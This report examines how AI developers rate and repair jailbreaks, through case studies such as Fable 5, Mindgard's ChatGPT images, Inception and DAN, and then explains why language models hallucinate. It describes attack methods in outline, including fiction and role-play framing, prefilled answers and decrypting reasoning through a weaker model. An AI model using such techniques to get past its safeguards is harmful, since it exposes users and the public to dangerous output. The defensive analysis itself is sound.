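Developers receive many jailbreak reports and have to decide which to fix first. In June 2026, after a dispute over a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. It was drafting them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

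| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts' work |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

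In the fuller draft, Anthropic adds the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

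The rating depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Mitchell (2026) reported the draft's publication on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which uses almost the same four criteria and scores each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware called the two proposals strikingly similar in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. Version 1.0 was still a public draft, since the Forum invited comments until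 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

Other scales weigh different factors. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which the company uses to help decide whether a finding is eligible for its bounty, bases 40% of the score on how many developers and models a technique affects. A jailbreak that works on models from a fifth of developers, and on a fifth of all models tested, can score at most 6.8 out of 10, however dangerous its output. Anthropic's four criteria don't include the number of developers affected.

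Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers also have a reason to understate severity, because admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Outsiders may judge the same jailbreak very differently. In the Fable 5 dispute, the US government restricted access to the model after Anthropic didn't immediately fix a jailbreak. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the severity of that jailbreak remained contested. Anthropic has since said that it will start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and that it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The team should shorten the wait for someone to read a report, but confirming the severity still takes time.

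A fund tip would score zero for capability gain, even if the scale covered finance, because anyone can find one elsewhere. The bank has to consider other factors, such as whether ordinary customers could find the trick by accident and whether the answers break financial regulations.

### Choosing what to change

The bank could block a phrase from the story, add a sentence about fiction to its system prompt or retrain its topic classifier. Only the developer can retrain the main model.

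| Change | Time needed | What it is likely to stop | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist entry | Minutes | The same words and close spellings | Blocks harmless messages that contain those words |
| System-prompt edit | Minutes to write, longer to test | Some related wordings, depending on the model | May change answers to permitted questions |
| Retrained classifier | Three weeks or less in one case at Anthropic | Many variants of the same technique | Usually blocks more harmless messages that resemble the attack |
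| Retrained model | Often has to wait for the next version | Potentially a whole class of attacks | May change behaviour on any subject |

The times aren't directly comparable, because a developer that guards against weapons has to test a change far more thoroughly than a bank that blocks one phrase. Anthropic's three weeks run from Fable 5's release to the announcement of the new classifier, so training the classifier may have taken much less time.

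The bank can edit the system prompt quickly because it can describe the problem in ordinary language, but the effects are hard to predict, as Lei and colleagues' tests showed. An instruction to decline financial questions in fiction might also stop the assistant from explaining a card fee with an invented example.

Retraining the main model can address the weakness itself, but it affects everything the model does, so developers have to recheck its general ability, its other refusals and its willingness to answer harmless questions. The new training examples may also teach the model to recognise one kind of attack without teaching it the general rule.

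Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and cites this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true if Google means fixing the weakness in the model, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean adding a filter around it. The long-term work would then be no reason to refuse reports, since a report can lead to a useful filter much sooner.

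### Building a patch from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could block a kind of jailbreak after seeing only a few successful attacks. The researchers used six known strategies, including writing requests in code and leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. Each strategy had a standard form and a variant that the defences would not see in advance, such as a different code. The researchers applied the strategies to 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the defences, and to two other sets of 100 to test the defences against the standard forms and the unseen variants.

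One example is very little to train a classifier on. Peng and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, summarise how the example worked and then write similar attacks for other harmful requests. They call this method jailbreak proliferation and used it to generate 1,000 attempts for each strategy. They then built five kinds of patch using these attacks and harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

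| Patch | How it works | Result on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks, much like blocklist entries | Much weaker than on the standard forms |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns to separate the vectors of attacks from those of harmless messages | Much weaker than on the standard forms |
| Examples for the input filter | The filter, itself a language model, receives the five most similar attacks with each message | Held up better than the first two |
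| Retrained input filter | Further training on the generated attacks changes the filter itself | Best of the five |
| Added instruction | A language model writes text that the software adds to the end of each user message | Sometimes better than on the standard forms |

The patches were tested on GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each with the same input filter, Llama Guard 2. After one example of each strategy, the retrained filter reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the standard forms and 93.6% on the unseen variants. Text patterns also worked well on the standard forms, reducing the rate more than fifteenfold after one example, but their effectiveness dropped much more on the variants than the filter's did.

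The difference between a 99.6% and a 93.6% reduction matters when an attacker can keep trying. If an attack originally worked half the time, it would still work 0.2% of the time after the first reduction and 3.2% after the second. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% and 80%, respectively.

More examples of each jailbreak generally helped. Generating more variants from each example also made a large difference, but using a more capable model to write them brought only modest gains. A developer with one good report can therefore make up for some of the missing examples by using more computing power to generate variants.

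All five patches increased refusals of harmless WildChat messages, though by margins Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. The retrained filter increased them least, partly because they had set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. They acknowledge that training it on WildChat probably also helped it on this test. WildChat had already been filtered for inappropriate content, so it is a weak test of how the patches affect borderline requests, such as a security researcher's questions.

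The experiment also starts after someone has noticed the jailbreak. It assumes the developer can identify successful attacks by examining answers users have already received, so it leaves out the delays in reporting and reproducing a case. The unseen variants were also fixed in advance, but a person who could study the patched filter and change the attack might find a better way around it.

Developers have since used similar methods on deployed models. Anthropic generates many versions of known attacks for its classifiers, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. Anthropic says the classifier it retrained in June 2026 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That is close to Peng and colleagues' result for attacks of a kind the filter had seen, but Anthropic gives no comparable figure for unseen variants.

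FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that an attacker could cheaply get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from two of four leading models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four models. Because the techniques were already public, those developers' delay in fixing jailbreaks can't come only from waiting for someone to discover the attack.

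### Testing the patch on harmless messages

Before releasing a new classifier, the bank should test it on other versions of the story trick, on old jailbreaks that earlier patches stopped, and on ordinary messages. A hurried team is most likely to skimp on the ordinary messages.

Suppose the stricter classifier wrongly blocks another 0.5% of the bank's 99,000 allowed messages a day. That adds 495 wrongly blocked messages, raising the daily total from 1,980 to 2,475. If customers try the story trick 20 times a day and the new classifier catches every attempt, the bank turns away about another 25 legitimate questions for each fund tip it prevents.

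A small test can miss this. If the bank tries the classifier on 100 allowed messages, there is a 61% chance that none will be among the extra 0.5%. With 1,000 messages, the chance drops below 1%. The bank could also have the new classifier score a full day's messages while the old one still makes the decisions. Employees would then check a sample of the messages on which the two disagree. This gives a much better estimate but takes at least a day, during which the jailbreak still works.

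For a dangerous subject, the developer may lower the classifier's threshold at once, accept more false positives and train a more precise version later. If the bank did this and the better classifier took three weeks, the temporary one would block about 10,400 more legitimate questions. That would be too many to block just to stop fund tips, but it would be reasonable if the jailbreak gave reliable help with a weapon.

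### Releasing it to everyone who needs it

A developer can install a new classifier on its own servers and protect every customer who sends messages through them, but a retrained model protects only the deployers that switch to it. The bank may have good reason to stay on an older version for a while, because it has tested its system prompt, borderline cases and output filter on that version and would have to repeat those tests to switch. Until it switches, its customers can still use any jailbreak that only the new model resists.

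The developer can use the same text classifier for both versions, but each version will normally need its own probe because a probe depends on one model's internal activity. The developer can also withdraw the old model from its service, which forces deployers still using it to switch even if they have not finished testing.

None of this works for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have or stop them from removing the safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic modified the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals, and that the modified model refused only 6% of harmful requests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but the general method for removing refusals is well known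 and doesn't depend on Anthropic's figures.

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers also takes over part of the developer's job. It has to watch for new versions, install them and supply any classifiers it wants around the model. How much work this takes depends partly on the model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate in those tests.

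### Checking again after release

Once the new classifier is deployed, the bank's engineer repeats the original attack and its variants on the live system, because a wrong setting can leave the patch switched off. She also searches the logs for earlier uses of the attack. If the assistant recommended funds to other customers before the repair, the bank may have to contact them.

A week later, someone reports that the assistant gives fund tips in the form of a play. The engineer has to find out whether the classifier missed a variant it should have caught or the play exploits a different weakness. If it's a missed variant, she can generate more examples and retrain the classifier, but more examples of stories may not help with a different weakness.

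She should add both attacks to a permanent test set and run it before every later change, since retraining a classifier on new attacks can make it worse at catching old ones. The bank also has to run the set whenever the developer replaces the main model, because a system-prompt edit that stopped the trick on one version may not work on the next.

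## How long fixes have taken

How long the bank's engineer takes to fix the story trick depends on what counts as a fix. She might block the customer's exact phrase within a few hours of his report. Training a classifier that also catches plays, letters and film scripts might take her another three weeks. The underlying weakness, that the model will recommend funds inside a piece of fiction, may last until the developer replaces the model, and perhaps longer.

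A company that announces a fix may mean any of the three. Few public cases include enough dates to show how long even one of them took. The best documented case is Claude Fable 5, whose repair became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

### Claude Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
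| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives an export-control order covering both models |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering |
| 15 June | Anthropic's safeguards and security staff reportedly meet the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
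| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls the order the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and the first failed request came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Switching a model off is the quickest way to stop a jailbreak, but it also cuts off every legitimate user.

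The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic, the researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. This is the jailbreak that Katie Moussouris disputed, in which the model refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix it.

Moussouris read the White House's report on the jailbreak because Anthropic asked for her opinion, and she says the company isn't paying her for it. Willison quotes her as saying that the testers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She calls this everyday defensive work and says the testers didn't bypass any safeguard.

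Anthropic's own tests support her on one point, though the company had an obvious interest in the result. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit.

The government took the report more seriously, and the administration said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued the order after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. CNAS also says researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, whereas Anthropic mentions only Amazon's researchers. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

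Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. If testers could get past the safeguards within three days of release, officials had reason to worry about what else might get through. But the demonstration was weak evidence of unusual danger if Haiku 4.5 could do the same.

Sources disagree about what caused the order. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* attributes it to a different jailbreak, which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published a few days earlier. Anthropic and CNAS both attribute it to Amazon's report, and their agreement makes that account more likely. 0DIN, which also promotes its own scanner for such tests, says it ran its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 as soon as the model came out.

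Some jailbreak claims turn out to be partly false. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that after a researcher said he had jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of his examples didn't come from the model and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Someone has to check such claims before a repair can start, and this takes time away from genuine reports.

### What the eighteen days measure

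The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, but that period included negotiation, so it doesn't show how long the engineering took. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, went back to selected US organisations four days before the controls on Fable 5 ended. A better classifier can't explain that order, so the government was probably deciding partly by who would use each model. Willison also cites an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the dispute might come down to Anthropic's attitude.

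The engineering took at most the three weeks between Fable 5's release and the announcement of the new classifier. Other developers might need longer, because Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the release and was under unusual pressure to finish.

SANS, a security training organisation, describes the technique in Amazon's report as "now fixed". Anthropic itself claims that the new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may be too vague to help an attacker. Willison wrote in 2025, about prompt injection, that 99% is a failing grade in application security. The remaining failures matter less here if they give an attacker only what many other models would provide.

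The repair caused more false positives for legitimate programmers, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The company reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

By September, part of the fix had become a matter of deciding what to allow. Fable 5.1's looser rules let users search for software flaws and permit most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained in June. This fits Moussouris's view that much of it was ordinary defensive work, though Anthropic may also have loosened the rules because it had become more confident in its other safeguards.

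The remaining weakness is hard to remove because a model has to recognise a security flaw to repair it. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

The company has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for officials to test. That could shorten the argument next time, even if engineering a fix takes just as long.

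### Violent images from ChatGPT

In May 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported a different kind of failure to OpenAI. When its researchers slightly changed a widely circulated instruction, ChatGPT produced violent and sexualised images they hadn't requested.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* reports that OpenAI first replied with an automated message. Mindgard believes the company later tried to block the instruction, but small changes to the wording still worked. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated and added further safeguards. The researchers then made more small changes and still obtained disturbing images.

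If Mindgard is right, OpenAI first blocked the images some time between the report in May and the BBC's enquiry, and its second attempt still did not cover the variants. The published account gives no success rates, so OpenAI's changes may have made such images much rarer without stopping them completely. Mindgard also sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when its findings attract attention.

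Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the instruction "perfectly innocent-looking", so an input filter would find few signs of a violation in it. A check on the finished image can examine the content directly, but it must still account for context, because OpenAI allows extreme gore in some scientific, historical, news and artistic settings.

Something similar happened with another Mindgard finding, a way to make fake nude images of real people by replacing faces. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the researchers said an alternative method still worked, and they produced a new image as evidence. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence and had no part in the research, told reporters that better protections often lead people to invent new ways around them.

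It is unclear from IBTimes UK's account whether the BBC's enquiry caused the second round of safeguards or came while OpenAI was already preparing them. The difference matters to a person reporting a jailbreak, because she can't tell from an automated reply whether anyone is working on the problem, and going to a journalist may look like the only way to find out.

### Two jailbreaks that worked on rival chatbots

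When several companies share a weakness, each company fixes it on its own schedule. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* described two such weaknesses. One, called Inception, relies on fictional scenarios, much like the bank's story trick. The other starts by asking a model how it should not answer. Almost the same wording worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Mistral, and Inception also worked on Meta's.

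The note rates the jailbreaks as low-severity on their own, but says their success across so many products points to a systemic weakness. That is plausible, because all these models have to handle legitimate requests for fiction and questions about bad answers. A novelist may want a criminal to sound convincing, and a teacher may ask for an example of a poor reply.

The center notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X (then listed as the company behind Grok) on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, 50 days after notifying most of the companies, 38 days after Meta and 17 days after X. These intervals show how much notice the companies had before publication, but not when any of them changed its product.

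The note says that various affected companies had provided statements and altered their services, but it includes a statement only from DeepSeek and records that the center had received none from the other six companies listed. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. It promised to keep improving its protection but gave no date for a fix. A note about ordinary software would normally list the version that contains the fix, so that users could check whether they have it. A deployer that rented one of these models in April 2025 couldn't tell from the note whether its own assistant was still vulnerable.

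David Kuszmar, who reported Inception, returned to the subject in a July 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a summary of that article, says his exploits worked on nearly all the major models. Kuszmar wants companies to slow deployment, publish more about their systems and support large-scale safety research before building the technology further into society.

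A Greek news report, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), says that Kuszmar worked with staff at the Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT center, and found seven kinds of jailbreak. Two worked on Claude, and he reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He also says that Anthropic didn't answer his reports and that even the simplest blocklist would have stopped those prompts.

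If he is right, Claude was vulnerable to the original wording more than a year after the center notified Anthropic. That would be worse than OpenAI's difficulty with variants, because a first fix should at least block a known prompt.

However, the evidence is thin. The retest is one researcher's claim, reported second-hand. iGuRu.gr links to the July article in which Kuszmar set out the original findings, so it can't confirm his later retest. A handful of successes also wouldn't establish the success rate.

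The word "resolved" has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have blocked the prompts on one version of Claude and lost the protection when it released another. It may have judged that the answers gave no meaningful help, or an employee may simply have closed the report. These possibilities call for different remedies, but the person who sent the report can't tell from the status which one applies.

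### How long older jailbreaks lasted

In the early months of ChatGPT, attackers could use a working prompt for much longer. One of the best known was "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which asked the model to play a character without restrictions. Users could add it to almost any forbidden request. CNAS classes it as a universal jailbreak because it worked across unrelated subjects.

In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days and still worked when the researchers tested it. They also found 28 user accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, so a company that blocked one version would soon have faced another.

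The 240 days are counted from when the prompt first appeared online, not from when it was reported to OpenAI. The figure is a good indication of how long a public jailbreak could remain useful, though a poor measure of how fast the company could work. Developers had far fewer safeguards then, so it shouldn't be applied to current models.

By the time Palo Alto Networks, a security company, tested consumer chatbots, DAN no longer worked well. But all the products were still vulnerable to some kind of jailbreak, and one was also vulnerable to another attack that had been known for some time. The company had expected products to be better protected than the models behind them, because deployers can add their own filters.

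Developers can block a famous prompt without stopping the method behind it. DAN relied on role-play, which was still among the methods that worked against Anthropic's classifiers in the public challenge of February 2025. The attackers in that challenge had to work much harder than someone pasting in DAN in early 2023, so role-play had become less dangerous.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a weakness has been fixed. In June 2026, Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of attacks, published by researchers in 2023, that use automated search to find text that weakens a model's refusals. He thought the company's classifiers were relevant but didn't find a clear answer. Developers seldom have a reason to say they have stopped such a class of attacks, since one counterexample would embarrass them.

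### Fixes that lasted

The most durable fixes in the public record removed something the attack needed, so the model no longer had to recognise the attack. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models no longer support prefilling, a feature that let a deployer's software write the beginning of the model's answer.

Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, reports that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service also reject prefilled answers. Their servers check the order of the messages before the model receives them. If a customer's software sends a message that would begin the model's answer, the server refuses the request whatever the message contains, so rewording it doesn't help an attacker.

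The protection applies only where a provider enforces the rule. Do found that both open-weight and closed models were vulnerable when accessed through services that still accept prefilled answers. According to Willison, Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepts them.

Removing prefilling blocks one method of attack but doesn't necessarily fix the underlying weakness, because an attacker can still ask the model to begin its answer in a particular way. Deployers also lose a convenient way to control the format of an answer, and the blocked-message rate doesn't measure that loss.

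Another repair involved a more conventional fault. Some providers encrypt a model's reasoning before sending it to the customer's software, which can then return it with the next message without the customer reading it. In a 2026 paper that Willison describes, researchers found that all the models in a family used the same encryption key. A customer could therefore give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to the weakest model in the family and get that model to reveal the text.

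The researchers reported this to the providers, all of which acknowledged the report. Afterwards, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. A provider could prevent such attacks by giving each model its own key, which requires no retraining and no judgement about what a message means. Rewording the request to the weak model wouldn't help then, because it couldn't decrypt the text, whereas a new wording might still work if the provider only taught the weak model to refuse.

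### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time to a first block | Variants | The weakness itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Under 5 hours from the order by switching the model off; at most three weeks from release for the new classifier | No published figure | Remains, because repairing a flaw requires recognising it |
| ChatGPT images, May to June 2026 | Unknown, but after the May report | Small changes reportedly worked after two rounds of safeguards | Apparently remains |
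| Inception, reported to most companies in March 2025 | Unknown; Anthropic marked it "resolved" | The original wording reportedly still worked on Claude in 2026 | Apparently remains on Claude |
| Earliest of Shen and colleagues' five most effective prompts, 2023 | More than 240 days online and still working | Users kept improving such prompts | Role-play still had some success in 2025 |
| Prefilling | Unknown; Anthropic removed the feature in Claude 4.6 | Rewording doesn't help where the server rejects prefilled answers | Refusals may still depend on an answer's opening words |
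| Shared encryption key, 2026 | Unknown, but after the researchers' report | The same attacks stopped working; no result for others | Gone if each model now has its own key |

Attackers can find new jailbreaks faster than developers can make most of these repairs. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. It also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days, though Anthropic didn't count the result as a complete universal jailbreak. Most attackers would need longer, but developers can't rely on repairs alone if a skilled team can find a new jailbreak in a day and a classifier takes two weeks to train.

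These cases can't be used to estimate an average repair time. Jailbreaks that developers block on the day they're reported rarely make the news, while a failed repair gives the person who reported the problem a reason to go public. Non-disclosure agreements hide other successful fixes. Some failures also stay hidden, because criminals who have a working jailbreak don't publish it.

The table also cannot be used to rank companies. Anthropic appears often, partly because it publishes more about its safeguards than most developers do and partly because the government's order drew attention to it. Other developers may have had slower fixes that nobody has documented.

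The cases are better evidence of what can happen. A provider can cut off a model within hours. A company can respond twice to a report and still miss small changes in wording. A report can be closed while its author says that the original prompt still works. One well-documented example is enough to establish each possibility, but the claim about Inception needs an independent test first.

To measure repair times properly, someone would have to record, for every serious report, when the developer received it, when the model first blocked the reported prompt, and when the model passed a test on variants not used to build the patch. They would then have to retest the prompt and the variants on later models. CNAS has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency jointly receive new reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models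 from different developers. If those agencies also published the dates, outsiders could compare repair times without waiting for a dispute to make them public.

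## Hallucination as a separate reliability problem

Even if the bank fixed every jailbreak within an hour, its assistant could still answer an ordinary question about overdraft fees with "£12 a month" when the fee is £20. This answer is on topic and contains no forbidden word, so even a perfect topic filter would pass it. To catch the error, a filter would have to check the answer against the bank's current price list.

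If 20,000 of the bank's daily messages ask for a fact and the assistant gets 1% of them wrong, it misinforms 200 customers a day.

### The Air Canada ruling

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay for one such answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, people who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out reductions after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and didn't get the refund.

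Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

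The case may not strictly involve a hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the false answer could have come from an outdated script instead of a language model. Business Law Today notes that the ruling isn't a court decision, which limits its weight as a precedent. But either way, Moffatt received a false answer, and a topic filter would have let it through because an airline's chatbot is supposed to discuss fares.

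### Why training on true text still produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucination with ordinary statistics. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

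Their theory begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model can produce falsehoods after this stage even if every training document was true. The proof links writing true statements to the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones.

In that task, half the statements are valid ones of the kind found in the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort them without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It counts a statement as valid if the probability is above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues then show that

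err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is wrong.
- err_iiv is the share of statements the model missorts ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of such statements in the kind of text it learned from.

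A model can misclassify a statement in either direction, and both mistakes lead it to write errors. If it gives an error a probability above the cut-off, it will write that error some of the time. If it gives true statements probabilities below the cut-off, they can take up only a little probability, at most 1/|E| each. But a well-calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the real text does, so most of the remainder falls on errors.

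A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and δ is 1%, at least 0.20 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 18%, of the birthday statements it writes will be wrong.

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have come across the date in training. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

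The exact theorem subtracts several corrections from that 20%. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the rule of thumb is accurate only for very large training sets.

Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because these appear often in the training text. They are more likely to get the bank's overdraft fee wrong, since it may appear in only one price list or not at all.

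Rare facts aren't the only cause of hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, probably because it receives tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model can solve that kind of problem, but reasoning can't recover a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data.

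### Why tests reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. They then compare the models on tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only a little.

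OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a different rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the tester chooses. If a model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

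c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so answering pays only above that level of confidence.

| t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula makes it 3.)

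The bank could use the same rule to decide when its assistant should answer. If one wrong answer about a fee does as much harm as nine right ones do good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A much lower probability would be enough for questions about parking at the branch.

In the Nature version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) recommend printing the scoring rule next to each question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models declined to answer more often when the penalty for errors was larger. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, the score they would have received for never answering. Stating the penalty therefore isn't enough, because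 a model also has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### Whether hallucination is avoidable

Several researchers have argued that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reply that this holds only for well-calibrated models that have only been pretrained. Someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know".

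That is a valid counterexample, but it has the same drawback as the bank's 300 approved answers. A more useful assistant has to answer questions that nobody listed, so it must estimate its own confidence well. OpenAI argues that estimating confidence is easier than answering correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

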